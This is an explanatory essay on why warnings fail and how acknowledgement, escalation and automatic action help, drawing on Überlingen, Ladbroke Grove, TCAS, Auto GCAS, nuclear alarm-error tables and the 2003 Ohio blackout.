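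The Potomac collision led to a similar dispute about aircraft in flight. Aircraft in busy US airspace must already broadcast their positions, but they need not carry ADS-B In, the equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcasts. In 2026, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require ADS-B In with audible alerts. With this equipment, the jet's crew would have had about a minute to identify the helicopter instead of 19 seconds, according to figures in AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act*. Of two bills in Congress in February 2026, the ROTOR Act set a deadline of the end of 2031 for the requirement, while the ALERT Act left it to negotiated rulemaking, which the NTSB considered inadequate. In September, the NTSB rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its Potomac recommendations unacceptable, including the one on ADS-B In, according to Airways' *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses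 to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Direct and relayed warnings can also contradict each other. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the events to the second.

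Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that part of German airspace. Two were on duty, but one went to rest in a lounge at about 21:15 UTC. Management had tolerated this night-time habit for years. The other controller was working at two adjacent desks with separate radio frequencies, and moved between them on his chair. He had one assistant, who was not qualified to control traffic.

Technicians were reorganising the control system that night and had switched the radar display to a fallback mode, which disabled the visual warning of a conflict between two aircraft. The display did not show that the warning was off, and the controller did not know. The warning normally appeared two minutes before the system predicted that two aircraft would come too close. That night, it would probably have appeared at about 21:33, roughly two and a half minutes before the collision.

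The technicians also needed to switch off the main telephone system. The controller refused at first but agreed a few minutes later, and the lines to neighbouring centres went dead at 21:23. Nobody had told those centres about the work. A backup system allowed outgoing calls but not incoming ones, and it had a fault. The controller's seven attempts to reach Friedrichshafen airport about a delayed Airbus took up much of his attention.

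Both aircraft were at flight level 360 and approaching each other at right angles. The centre at Karlsruhe could see them on radar, and its own conflict warning worked.

| Time (UTC) | Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | 128 | Karlsruhe's system warns of the conflict |
| 21:33:36 | 116 | Karlsruhe starts calling Zurich |
| 21:33:49 | 103 | Last moment at which a normal descent would have kept the aircraft properly separated |
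| 21:34:42 | 50 | Collision-avoidance equipment announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | The equipment tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| 21:35:00 | 32 | An audible conflict warning goes off in Zurich, but nobody hears it |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
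| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Karlsruhe tried to call Zurich eleven times, even using the priority button, and heard first a busy signal and then a ringing tone. If Zurich had answered the first call at once, the controller would have had 13 seconds to understand the problem and start a normal descent. Technicians had the main lines working again by 21:34:37 but did not tell the controller. Nobody answered the three calls from Karlsruhe that reached Zurich in the last 48 seconds.

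The Karlsruhe controllers could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency. They did not consider this because the rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach. The BFU thinks a broadcast would have caused confusion and very probably not prevented the collision, and it could not establish whether either crew was listening to that frequency. The BFU may be right about that night, but a general rule that nobody may bypass the responsible party without that party's agreement prevents escalation when the party doesn't answer, which is when escalation is needed.

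The collision-avoidance equipment warned the crews directly and coordinated its advice so one aircraft would climb while the other descended. Simulations showed that the first advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. But the Tupolev's crew was already obeying an instruction to descend from the controller, who did not know about the advisory to climb. When a copilot pointed out the advisory, the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. International rules at the time were incomplete and partly contradictory about which instruction should take priority.

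The controller saw the Tupolev descending, considered the conflict solved and turned back to the Airbus. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds and did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. He did not hear the Boeing crew's report because both pilots transmitted at once and the Airbus crew was calling on the other frequency.

The BFU recommended that pilots follow an advisory even if a controller contradicts it. For Zurich, it recommended at least two controllers on active duty at all times, telephone systems that automatically reroute incoming calls, and an audible conflict warning that continues until the controller acknowledges it. It also recommended that the display show when the conflict warning is unavailable.

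### Should controllers see cockpit advisories?

An automatic message could tell a controller about an advisory without waiting for the crew. EUROCONTROL's *FARADS (Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study)* (2007) modelled the delays and found that a controller who relies on radio reports learns of an advisory 30 seconds after the pilots on average, but would know within nine seconds in 95% of cases with an automatic message. Pilots report only 48% of climb or descend advisories, according to SKYbrary's *RA Downlink* (2025), an article in an aviation safety encyclopedia.

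At Überlingen, an automatic message arriving nine seconds after the advisory would have reached the controller at 21:35:05, when he was already repeating his instruction to descend. That would have been too late to prevent the first instruction and probably the second, but it would have left 27 seconds to correct the mistake, more than twice as long as the Boeing crew's report did.

In an experiment described in EUROCONTROL's *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (2009), most of the 30 controllers, who came from ten centres, saw clear operational benefits in automatic messages, but they only watched recorded situations. In a later simulation, 12 controllers handled live traffic in 48 runs. They gave two instructions that contradicted an advisory, both in runs without automatic messages, but two are far too few to prove anything. According to the EUROCONTROL study, the messages may have drawn attention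 away from other aircraft, but SKYbrary reports no such effect in the simulations.

The main objection to showing advisories on controllers' screens concerns responsibility. Controllers must keep separating aircraft until a pilot reports an advisory. If a controller sees an unreported advisory, giving an instruction may contradict it, but staying silent may breach the duty to separate. The pilot does not know that the controller has seen the advisory. The advisory may also have changed by the time it appears on the screen, for example from "climb" to "descend".

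Many resolution advisories do not require a crew to depart from its clearance, so showing controllers every advisory would add clutter. False messages could also make controllers distrust the display. EUROCONTROL's *RA Downlink Workshop Report* (2006) records that the international controllers' federation was opposed in principle to showing controllers these advisories. According to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014), simulations in Germany confirmed that doing so was feasible but did not settle how much it would contribute to safety or which procedure would be best.

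Some air traffic services display advisories to controllers, while Britain's regulator asked its national provider not to. The faster message seems worth having, but only if a rule states what a controller must do on seeing it. Otherwise, the display could leave controllers unsure how to respond.

### Passing an unanswered warning on

At Zurich, no system passed the unheard warning on to the second controller, who was resting out of earshot. Escalation means sending a warning to another recipient, or to an automatic action, when no adequate answer comes in time. A typical sequence looks like this:

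1. The system sends the warning to the responder on duty. It allows a few seconds for the device's automatic receipt and longer for the person's answer.
2. If no receipt arrives, the system immediately tries another path to the same person, such as a phone call. Waiting longer for an answer would waste time, because the person probably never got the message.
3. If the person accepts, the system tells the other responders who is in charge and sets a deadline for the action.
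4. If the person refuses or does not answer in time, the system warns the next responder.
5. If the action deadline passes without evidence that the hazard is under control, the system again treats the warning as unanswered.
6. If nobody is left to ask, or too little time remains for a person to act, the system takes a preset automatic action.

Hospitals use systems that send alarms from a bedside monitor to nurses' handsets. IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical equipment, classifies these systems by how far staff may rely on them. The simplest only pass on information, and staff must not depend on them to learn of an alarm. A "distributed alarm system" checks that the alarm reached the handset and reports a failure if it did not. In a version "with operator confirmation", the nurse can also accept or reject responsibility for the alarm.

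Letting a nurse reject an alarm saves time. Suppose a system waits 60 seconds for an answer before alerting the next nurse, and the first nurse is in the middle of a sterile procedure. If she can reject the alarm with one tap after five seconds, the system alerts the next nurse 55 seconds sooner. A button that only means "seen" would be worse than no button here, because the system could treat her tap as acceptance and not alert anyone else.

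A nurse who accepts an alarm may be diverted by another emergency on the way, so the system still needs a deadline for the action. Staff should also check how their equipment's manual uses "escalation", since in the standard it means raising an alarm's priority or apparent urgency.

### Three responders

Suppose that three engineers can deal with a warning, and each answers within five minutes with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all three stay silent is

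0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

so at least one answers 99.2% of the time. If the system pages them in turn and waits five minutes for each, it reaches 80% after five minutes, 96% after ten and 99.2% after 15. If it pages all three at once, it reaches 99.2% after five.

The difference between paging people in turn and paging them all at once matters most when time is short. In the tank example from the first section, the horn must sound by minute 6. If a system pages people instead, starting at minute 1, it has time for only one five-minute wait. In that time, paging in turn reaches someone 80% of the time, while paging everyone at once reaches someone 99.2% of the time.

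But when all three engineers are paged, two or more will answer about 90% of the time, and each may see that a colleague has answered and leave the work to them. Some may not answer at all because they expect the others to. If sharing the page lowers each engineer's chance of answering from 0.8 to 0.4, at least one will answer only 78% of the time, slightly less than the 80% for a single engineer who knows that nobody else will respond.

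It is safer to page everyone, assign the warning to the first person who accepts, and tell the others that person's name. The system should resume paging if that person does not act in time. If paging three people for every warning is too disruptive, the system can page them one at a time when there is enough time and all at once when there is not.

Both figures assume that the engineers' silences have nothing to do with each other. Suppose instead that 5% of the time a single cause silences all three for at least 15 minutes, such as a failure of the paging service. Each engineer still answers 80% of pages overall, so the records for any one of them look the same as before. When the service works, each must therefore answer with probability 0.8 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.842. The chance that nobody answers becomes

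0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ = 0.054.

| Method | Time | Someone answers, independent silences | Someone answers, shared cause 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| In turn | 5 minutes | 80% | 80% |
| In turn | 10 minutes | 96% | 92.6% |
| In turn | 15 minutes | 99.2% | 94.6% |
| All at once | 5 minutes | 99.2% | 94.6% |

The share of warnings that nobody answers rises from one in 125 to about one in 19. Adding more engineers to the same paging service cannot raise the success rate above 95%. Paging engineers one after another has an advantage if the failure is brief, because a later page may get through after the service recovers.

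When none of the three engineers answers, the shared cause is the reason 93% of the time. The next step should therefore be a different channel or an automatic action, because a fourth page through the same service will probably fail too. Karlsruhe's eleven calls had the same weakness, since they all depended on Zurich's telephone system and the same busy controller.

### Broadcasts and the missing reply

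Governments in many countries warn the public through cell broadcast, in which a mobile network transmits one message to every phone within range of selected masts. The network does not need the phones' numbers, and the phones do not reply. Because they all receive the same transmission, a broadcast to a million phones takes no more capacity than a broadcast to ten.

A reply from each phone would remove this advantage. If 500,000 phones answered and the network could handle 2,000 replies a second, the replies would take more than four minutes, just when people were trying to call for help. The network can report which masts transmitted the message, but not how many phones received it or whether anyone read it. It repeats the broadcast for phones that were off or out of range, and phones that already have the message discard the copies.

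Replies are more practical among the organisations that distribute a warning. The Common Alerting Protocol, maintained by the standards consortium OASIS, is a format that lets one warning go out through phones, broadcasters, sirens and websites. It marks each message as an Alert, Update, Cancel, Ack or Error. A recipient sends an Ack to confirm that it has received and accepted a message. The Ack identifies that message by its sender, its identifier and the time it was sent. A recipient sends an Error to reject a message.

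Suppose a flood agency sends a warning to 40 broadcasters. Of these, 38 reply with an Ack, one replies with an Error and one doesn't reply. The agency knows which two to call, but not whether the other 38 put the warning on air. It also can't learn from Acks whether people are leaving the flood zone. For that it needs observations, such as traffic counts on the roads out.

A broadcast can also go straight to machines. ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's earthquake warning system, covers California, Oregon and Washington. Sensors near where an earthquake starts pick up its first, weaker waves, and computers estimate its location and size and publish an alert. Phones display the alert, and railways, water companies and fire stations can connect their control systems to receive it. San Francisco's BART railway uses the alerts to slow its trains automatically.

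Strong shaking travels at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so it reaches a railway 60 kilometres away after about 17 seconds. If the alert arrives seven seconds after the earthquake begins, ten seconds remain. If the alert triggers the brakes automatically, a train travelling at 30 metres a second that slows by one metre a second every second will be down to 20 when the shaking arrives, and will have lost more than half of its kinetic energy. If a dispatcher needed eight of those seconds to read the alert and radio the driver, the train would have slowed only to 28. Within about 25 kilometres of the epicentre, the shaking arrives before the alert, so neither automatic braking nor a dispatcher can slow the train in time.

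The train does not need to acknowledge the Geological Survey's alert before it brakes, and an acknowledgement would not change what the Survey does next. The railway does need to confirm that each train has slowed, and its own control system can check this. Each operator chooses how strong the predicted shaking must be before its machines act. A railway can choose a low threshold, because a false alert delays its passengers by a few minutes. A gas company has good reason to choose a higher one, because after shutting off a district it may need days to restore the supply while workers visit each home to relight the appliances safely.

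## Why an acknowledged warning may not be acted on

On most of Britain's main lines, a train driver who acknowledges a warning also stops the brakes from applying automatically. The Automatic Warning System (AWS) uses magnets between the rails, usually about 180 metres before a signal. If the signal is green, a bell or chime sounds in the cab. If it is red, yellow or double yellow, a horn sounds, and the brakes apply unless the driver presses a button within two or three seconds. A single yellow means the next signal may be red, and a double yellow gives the same warning one signal earlier.

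Pressing the button to acknowledge an AWS warning silences the horn, prevents automatic braking and turns a disc on the driver's desk, known as the sunflower, yellow and black as a reminder. AWS then does nothing to stop the driver from passing a red signal. McLeod, Walker and Mills, in *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, quote a railway writer's comment that "no-one ever thought that the driver would ignore the warning", which referred to the system's origins in the 1930s.

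### Ladbroke Grove, 5 October 1999

A commuter train leaving Paddington station in London passed signal SN109 at red and hit an express head-on at Ladbroke Grove. The collision and the fire that followed killed 31 people, including both drivers. The commuter train's driver had qualified about two weeks earlier. He had cancelled the Automatic Warning System (AWS) horn on the approach to SN109 and had been accelerating since the yellow signal before it.

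Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that the driver probably believed signal SN109 allowed him to proceed. The signal was already hard to see, and the low, bright sun made it harder. The horn could not correct his mistake because it sounds the same for yellow as for red. A driver who thinks he has seen a yellow signal expects the horn, so hearing it would have seemed to confirm his belief.

Drivers had passed signal SN109 at red eight times in the previous six years, so the problem was not limited to one inexperienced driver. Experienced drivers had made similar errors elsewhere, including at Purley in 1989, where the driver must have cancelled two AWS warnings before reaching the red signal.

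### How the press becomes automatic

McLeod, Walker and Mills studied AWS for the Rail Safety and Standards Board, the British rail industry's safety body. Of the 277 drivers they surveyed, 155 (56%) said they had at some time cancelled a warning "automatically". Most of the 155 said it had happened one to six times, and very few said it happened daily. Drivers may not notice every automatic press, so the true frequency could be higher.

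The researchers also had recorder data from one driver on one day. The horn was due 11 times. Seven times the driver was pressing the button before it sounded, apparently because he or she had seen the magnet on the track. The other four times, the driver took an average of 0.6 seconds to press it. The driver began braking after three of the 11 warnings and accelerated during or after five.

Eleven warnings are too few to show how drivers behave in general, but they illustrate why the habit forms. Accelerating after a horn is usually correct. Besides signals, AWS warns of speed restrictions and some level crossings, and a driver whose train is already running slowly often needs to take no action. Drivers therefore learn that they must press the button after every horn but need to brake only after some.

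The sunflower is a weak reminder for a similar reason. It shows only whether the last warning was a horn or a bell, so a driver who passes a yellow signal and then a speed-restriction magnet sees the same disc as after either one alone. More than three-quarters of the surveyed drivers had met a magnet they were not expecting. McLeod and colleagues concluded that using the horn for more purposes had probably made drivers less reliable. They also report that, between 1996 and 2002, the most common cause of trains passing red signals in Britain was a driver failing to respond to a caution signal. In these cases, the driver cancelled the warning correctly but misread the situation.

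Later incidents fit this description. After a train passed a red signal near Didcot in 2007, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (2008) found that the driver had probably expected the preceding yellow signal to clear, lost focus and cancelled two AWS warnings in quick succession without checking the signal. In Queensland, which uses a similar system, a driver passed a red signal in January 2018. The rail operator investigated and thought it likely that the driver had "unconsciously acknowledged" the warning, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Design of the automatic warning system (AWS)*.

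The AWS horn evidently makes some drivers look up. *Analysing and modelling train driver performance*, by McLeod, Walker and colleagues, cites an eye-movement study that found that at a significant proportion of signals, drivers were looking elsewhere until the AWS sound drew their attention. However, pressing the button to acknowledge the horn does not show that a driver has looked up.

### What the train protection system added

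The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which Britain's railways had largely installed by the end of 2003, can apply a train's brakes without the driver's agreement. A transmitter beside a red signal triggers the brakes of any train that passes over it. Two more transmitters, some distance before the signal, check the train's speed. The first of these starts a timer on the train, and if the train reaches the second before the timer runs out, it is going too fast and the brakes apply. The driver cannot release the brakes for about a minute.

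The speed check matters because a train needs room to stop. Signals commonly have about 180 metres of clear track beyond them. A train travelling at 40 miles an hour and braking at 1.2 metres per second squared stops in about 135 metres, which is within that distance. At 100 miles an hour it needs more than 800 metres, so a system that acted only at the signal could not stop it within the clear track.

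*Red means stop, doesn't it?* (Scott and Gibson, 2009) lists three dangers that the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) reduces: passing red signals, exceeding permanent speed limits and approaching the buffers at the end of a line too fast. TPWS covers only part of the gap left by the Automatic Warning System (AWS), because the railways fitted it mainly at signals that protect junctions and the basic version cannot always stop the fastest trains in time.

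A driver can also misunderstand the intervention. In one of the 20 situations that McLeod and colleagues developed, largely from discussions with drivers, TPWS stops a train that has passed a red signal. The driver does not notice the TPWS light, assumes that AWS applied the brakes for no reason, resets the system and drives on. British rules require the driver to speak to the signaller before moving, but this requirement prevents the error only if the driver realises what has happened.

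### Putting a number on the operator

Nuclear engineers have tried to estimate how often people fail to respond to alarms. The standard reference is Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (NUREG/CR-1278), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983. It estimates the probability of error in nuclear plant tasks, so that analysts can include human error when they calculate the risk of an accident.

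One of its tables covers annunciators, the panels of labelled lights that flash while a horn sounds. It gives the chance that an operator does not begin responding to a particular alarm when several go off close together.

| Alarms close together | Chance of not starting to respond to a given one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.003 |
| 6 | 0.005 |
| 7 | 0.009 |
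| 8 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 11 to 15 | 0.10 |
| 16 to 20 | 0.15 |
| 21 to 40 | 0.20 |
| More than 40 | 0.25 |

The figures for up to ten alarms come from a simple rule. The operator misses the first alarm they turn to with probability 0.0001 and the second with probability 0.001. The probability then roughly doubles with each further alarm, reaching 0.25 for the tenth. The table gives the average over the group, because the analyst does not know which alarm the operator will reach first. For three alarms, that is

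(0.0001 + 0.001 + 0.002) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.001.

An operator with ten alarms is about 500 times as likely to neglect a given alarm as an operator with one. The number of alarms facing the operators at Milford Haven was well within the range in the table's last row.

These numbers are based largely on expert judgement, and the handbook allows for errors of about a factor of ten in either direction. They apply to a staffed control room with trained operators, and they cover only the failure to start responding. If an operator responds promptly but closes the wrong valve, the analyst has to add that error separately.

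A deeper objection is that no single number can describe a person's response to an alarm. McLeod and colleagues endorse the psychologist Hollnagel's argument that such methods leave out the situation in which people act, and their own work on AWS supports it. A driver who has just heard four horns for speed restrictions is in a different state from one who has heard none for an hour, even if the next horn is the same for both. The table's trend is more believable than its individual values. Its figure of 0.0001 for a single alarm seems very optimistic when that alarm usually needs no action.

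### The one-in-ten credit

Process plants usually assume a much higher failure rate, one in ten, for an operator's response to an alarm. Engineers use this figure in layer-of-protection analysis, where they estimate how often something starts to go wrong and multiply that by the chance that each independent protection fails. If a tank would overfill once every ten years without protection, the alarm reduces this to once in 100 years. An automatic trip that fails one time in 100 reduces it further, to once in 10,000 years.

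The gap between one in ten and one in 10,000 is smaller than it looks, because the one-in-ten figure covers the whole chain, including the sensor, the decision and the valve. Suppose the alarm itself fails 2% of the time, the operator does not start to respond 1% of the time, chooses the wrong response 3% of the time, and fails to carry it out 3% of the time because a valve sticks or is the wrong one. The chance of failure is

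1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.087,

or about one in 11. If the alarm arrives with 12 others, the table raises the second figure from 1% to 10%, and the total rises to about 17%. With more than 40 alarms it is about 31%. A plant that takes the one-in-ten credit is therefore assuming that the alarm will not come during a flood, although a serious fault is likely to cause one.

The credit also depends on the operator having enough time, a written response, regular practice and an alarm whose sensor did not cause the problem. Operators often have too little time, as happened with the distillation column in the first section. A second alarm to the same operator does not justify another factor of ten, because an operator who is away will miss both.

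The one-in-ten failure rate for operator response is a convention, and few plants could prove that they achieve it. Real events that require the response are rare, so a plant would need decades of records to measure the rate directly. Drills can show that operators are too slow or don't know the response, but if everybody expects the alarm, a drill cannot show how often operators would miss a real one.

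### Two aircraft, one manoeuvre each

Aircraft collision-avoidance equipment leaves pilots much less to work out. The version on airliners, TCAS II, sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses their replies to estimate their distance, height and closing speed. It first alerts the pilots to the traffic. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb", usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest.

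If both aircraft have TCAS, their advisories must not send them the same way. The two units settle this by radio without involving the pilots:

1. The first unit to detect the threat chooses a direction, for example up.
2. It sends the other aircraft a message that rules out an upward manoeuvre there. The other unit's transponder replies automatically, which confirms receipt.
3. The other unit then chooses from the downward manoeuvres only, and sends back the matching restriction.
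4. Both units repeat their messages every second while the danger lasts.
5. If both chose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

Under the last rule, the units don't need to negotiate, because each transponder has a unique address and both units can work out which of them must change. A message can still be lost, as the Two Generals problem implies, but frequent repetition makes a lasting disagreement unlikely.

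These confirmations all pass between machines, and none shows that a pilot will comply. TCAS advisories are based on the pilot starting the manoeuvre within five seconds and reaching a climb or descent rate of about 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If two aircraft are at the same height and the advisories come 25 seconds before they would meet, each aircraft whose pilot responds this way climbs or descends about 460 feet in that time. This figure allows for the time it takes to build up vertical speed.

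| What the second crew does | Vertical separation |
|---|---|
| Follows the advisory within 5 seconds | About 920 feet |
| Follows it after 10 seconds | About 800 feet |
| Stays level | About 460 feet |
| Moves the opposite way at the same rate | None |

A late response therefore costs little, but an opposite one can cancel the other crew's correct response completely, as happened at Überlingen.

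Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory used radar recordings from the Boston area in the mid-2000s to compare pilots' responses with those assumed in the design of TCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance system. Only about one in eight responses to a "climb" advisory was as quick and strong as assumed. In nearly two-thirds of cases, the pilots moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently. In nearly a quarter, they moved the opposite way. Some pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and judged the advisory unnecessary.

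Those pilots may often have been right, since most advisories do not come seconds before an inevitable collision. But a pilot can identify the wrong aircraft, and cannot see what the other crew has been told to do. The figures are from one region and about 20 years old, so they do not show how today's crews behave, but they show that designers should not assume a standard pilot response.

A later version of the software, 7.1, checks whether its own aircraft is moving as the advisory requires. If one aircraft keeps going the wrong way, the system can reverse the advisories, so that the compliant crew receives an instruction that still separates the two aircraft. Some pilots had responded to "adjust vertical speed, adjust" by climbing or descending faster, so version 7.1 also replaced that instruction with "level off, level off".

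On some aircraft, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre that an advisory calls for. Airbus first certified this on the A380 in 2009 and later extended it to other models. If the autopilot starts the manoeuvre after one second instead of five, the aircraft gains another 100 feet of separation. Using the autopilot also prevents pilots from manoeuvring opposite to the advisory because of surprise or misreading, and from responding so excessively that they injure passengers or bring the aircraft close to a third aircraft. The pilots can still disconnect the autopilot if they decide to disregard an advisory.

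### When the pilot is unconscious

Fighter pilots may be unable to respond to any warning. Hard turns drain blood from the brain and can make a pilot lose consciousness for many seconds. Other pilots fly into the ground because they are disoriented or concentrating on a target. Before the US Air Force introduced the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014, flying a working aircraft into the ground accounted for about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, by the Air Force's count.

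Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When almost no margin is left, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot.

In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn, and his F-16 dived at more than 600 knots. His instructor repeatedly radioed "recover", but the student could not hear the calls. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive as he was regaining consciousness. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. This count is more convincing than most claims about prevented accidents, because the recorded flight path usually shows what would have happened next. But it includes only successes, so judging the system's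 overall effect requires comparing accident rates before and after 2014, when the system entered service on the F-16.

Pilots had long been wary of such a system, because an unwanted pull-up during low flying or an attack could itself be dangerous. Its designers therefore gave first priority to doing no harm, second to not getting in the pilot's way, and third to preventing collisions. In tests, pilots generally regarded an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began while they still had more than about a second and a half to recover the aircraft themselves. The system waits until that margin has gone, and the pilot can override it.

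An automatic recovery system can act later than a pilot because it needs almost no reaction time. An aircraft descending at 270 metres a second falls 540 metres in the two seconds a pilot takes to react, so a warning to the pilot has to come at least 540 metres higher than an automatic recovery. At low level, such a warning would sound often during normal flying, and pilots would learn to disregard it. An automatic system can therefore produce fewer false alarms than a warning about the same hazard.

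Auto GCAS cannot prevent some crashes because it cannot recover an aircraft that has too little speed or height left, and it depends on an accurate position and terrain map.

### Testing the remedies

Asking recipients to restate a warning makes it harder for them to acknowledge it without taking it in. McLeod and colleagues describe an experimental version of AWS that required the driver to answer with the colour of the approaching signal. As with a pilot's readback, a wrong answer would reveal a mistake, as it would have if a driver approaching SN109 had answered "yellow".

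Asking a driver to restate a signal's colour works as a check only if a person or system compares the answer with the actual signal, and ordinary AWS equipment on a train cannot distinguish yellow from red. The answer can also become a habit. If 98 of every 100 restrictive signals are yellow, a driver who always answers "yellow" is right 98% of the time but wrong at every red signal. If the train did receive the signal's colour, it could brake at a red signal without asking the driver. Restatement is most useful when the correct response requires human judgement, such as identifying which of several aircraft to avoid.

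Checking the physical effect is a stronger test of whether a warning was acted on, because it does not depend on what the recipient believes. *Nuclear power plant annunciator systems*, a study from the Pacific Northwest Laboratory in the United States, states that one function of an alarm system is to confirm whether the operators' response corrected the deviation.

A system can check whether a train driver has acted on a warning by measuring whether the train is slowing. Suppose a train travelling at 30 metres per second passes a yellow signal 1,000 metres before a red one. Normal braking at 0.7 metres per second squared takes about 643 metres, so the driver must begin within 12 seconds. Emergency braking at 1.1 metres per second squared takes about 409 metres and can begin as late as 19 seconds after the yellow signal. If the train has not started to slow by second 12, the system can warn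 the driver again, even if the driver pressed the button to acknowledge the first warning. It then has seven seconds before it must brake by itself.

The European Train Control System supervises trains by comparing their speed with a calculated braking curve. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Automatic warning system alert limitations*, Queensland's operator is introducing it, starting with a pilot line. Meanwhile, the operator has adjusted the volume of the AWS sounds to help drivers tell a restrictive signal from a green one. That may help a driver who is listening, but the system still checks only whether the driver presses the button. The operator's investigators thought that if AWS had prompted the driver to brake in the 2018 incident, the train would probably have stopped before the red signal or just past it.

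When a warning does not have its intended effect in time, the last remedy is automatic action. The main objection is that the automation may act on a false warning. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after an automatic function repeatedly pushed their noses down. A single faulty sensor on each aircraft had indicated that the nose was too high. The crews could switch the function off, but they first had to identify the problem while several other alerts were active. A person who could question the sensor would have been a valuable safeguard, but the design gave the pilots too little time and information to do this.

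A person who responds to warnings by habit is also a weaker filter against false ones than they appear. A driver who presses a button within 0.6 seconds has not checked whether the warning is true. Better protections against acting on a false warning are independent sensors that must agree, limited force, a late trigger, and an override that the operator can use without first diagnosing the problem. Auto GCAS has a late trigger and a simple override, whereas the 737 MAX function relied on one sensor and could act again after the pilots had corrected it.

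How certain the automation must be depends on what a mistake costs. If a false action costs F and a missed hazard costs M, and the action fully prevents the hazard, acting is better when the chance that the warning is true exceeds

F ÷ (F + M).

If a needless plant shutdown costs £200,000 and an explosion costs £50 million, the plant should shut down whenever the chance that the warning is true exceeds about 0.4%, even though most such warnings may be false. Stopping a train is close to this case. If acting on a false warning could crash an aircraft and so could ignoring a true one, the losses are equal and the threshold rises to 50%. Pushing an airliner's nose down is close to that case.

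Frequent false actions do further harm, which the formula omits unless the designer adds it to F. Operators may disable the system or learn to reset it without asking why it acted, like the driver who resets TPWS and drives on. A reliable system carries the opposite risk, because people who trust it put less effort into checking it, which McLeod and colleagues describe as a normal effect of trust. A backup that works well can therefore gradually become the only protection left.

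## Detecting a dead warning system and acting on silence

When no alarms are active, a control room's screens look the same whether the plant is safe or the alarm system has failed. A sender who gets no reply should assume that the warning did not arrive. Recipients also need a rule for silence, because otherwise they will assume that silence means there is no danger.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada, according to The Register (2004). It started on the network of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose alarm software had stopped working nearly two hours earlier. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report, *August 14th Blackout*, reconstructs the failure.

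FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an alarm. New data piled up behind that alarm and overflowed the software's buffers, and no further alarms reached the operators' consoles or the log. FirstEnergy had nothing to alert anyone that the alarm software had failed. The rest of the computer system kept collecting correct data and sending it to neighbouring organisations, so they could see faults on FirstEnergy's lines that its own operators had missed.

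| Time (EDT) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm software stalls soon afterwards |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects |
| 14:32 | The neighbouring utility AEP calls about this, but FirstEnergy's operators have seen nothing |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarm software fails, and the stalled software moves to the backup server |
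| 14:54 | The backup server fails too |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and fails |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarm software stays frozen |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and fails |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line fails for good |
| 15:42 | An operator tells IT staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers" |
| 16:05:57 | The overloaded Sammis–Star line disconnects, and the cascade begins |
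| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants are offline |

The operators had plenty of clues. When AEP called again at 15:19, FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had received no alarms and so saw no problem. Paper charts on the control-room wall kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines, but there is no sign that anybody noticed. The Perry nuclear plant called three times about voltage swings. By then the operators suspected a fault, but they thought it was on somebody else's network.

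Parts of the failure did trigger a warning. Each failed server automatically paged the IT staff, but they did not tell the control room. After the restart at 15:08, diagnostics showed that every process was running, so the IT staff considered the problem solved without asking the operators whether alarms were arriving.

MISO, which oversaw the regional grid, had software that could have predicted the overloads. An analyst had switched off the trigger that ran it every five minutes while he fixed a fault, then forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. His colleagues discovered this at about 14:40, but a second problem kept the software from working fully until 16:04.

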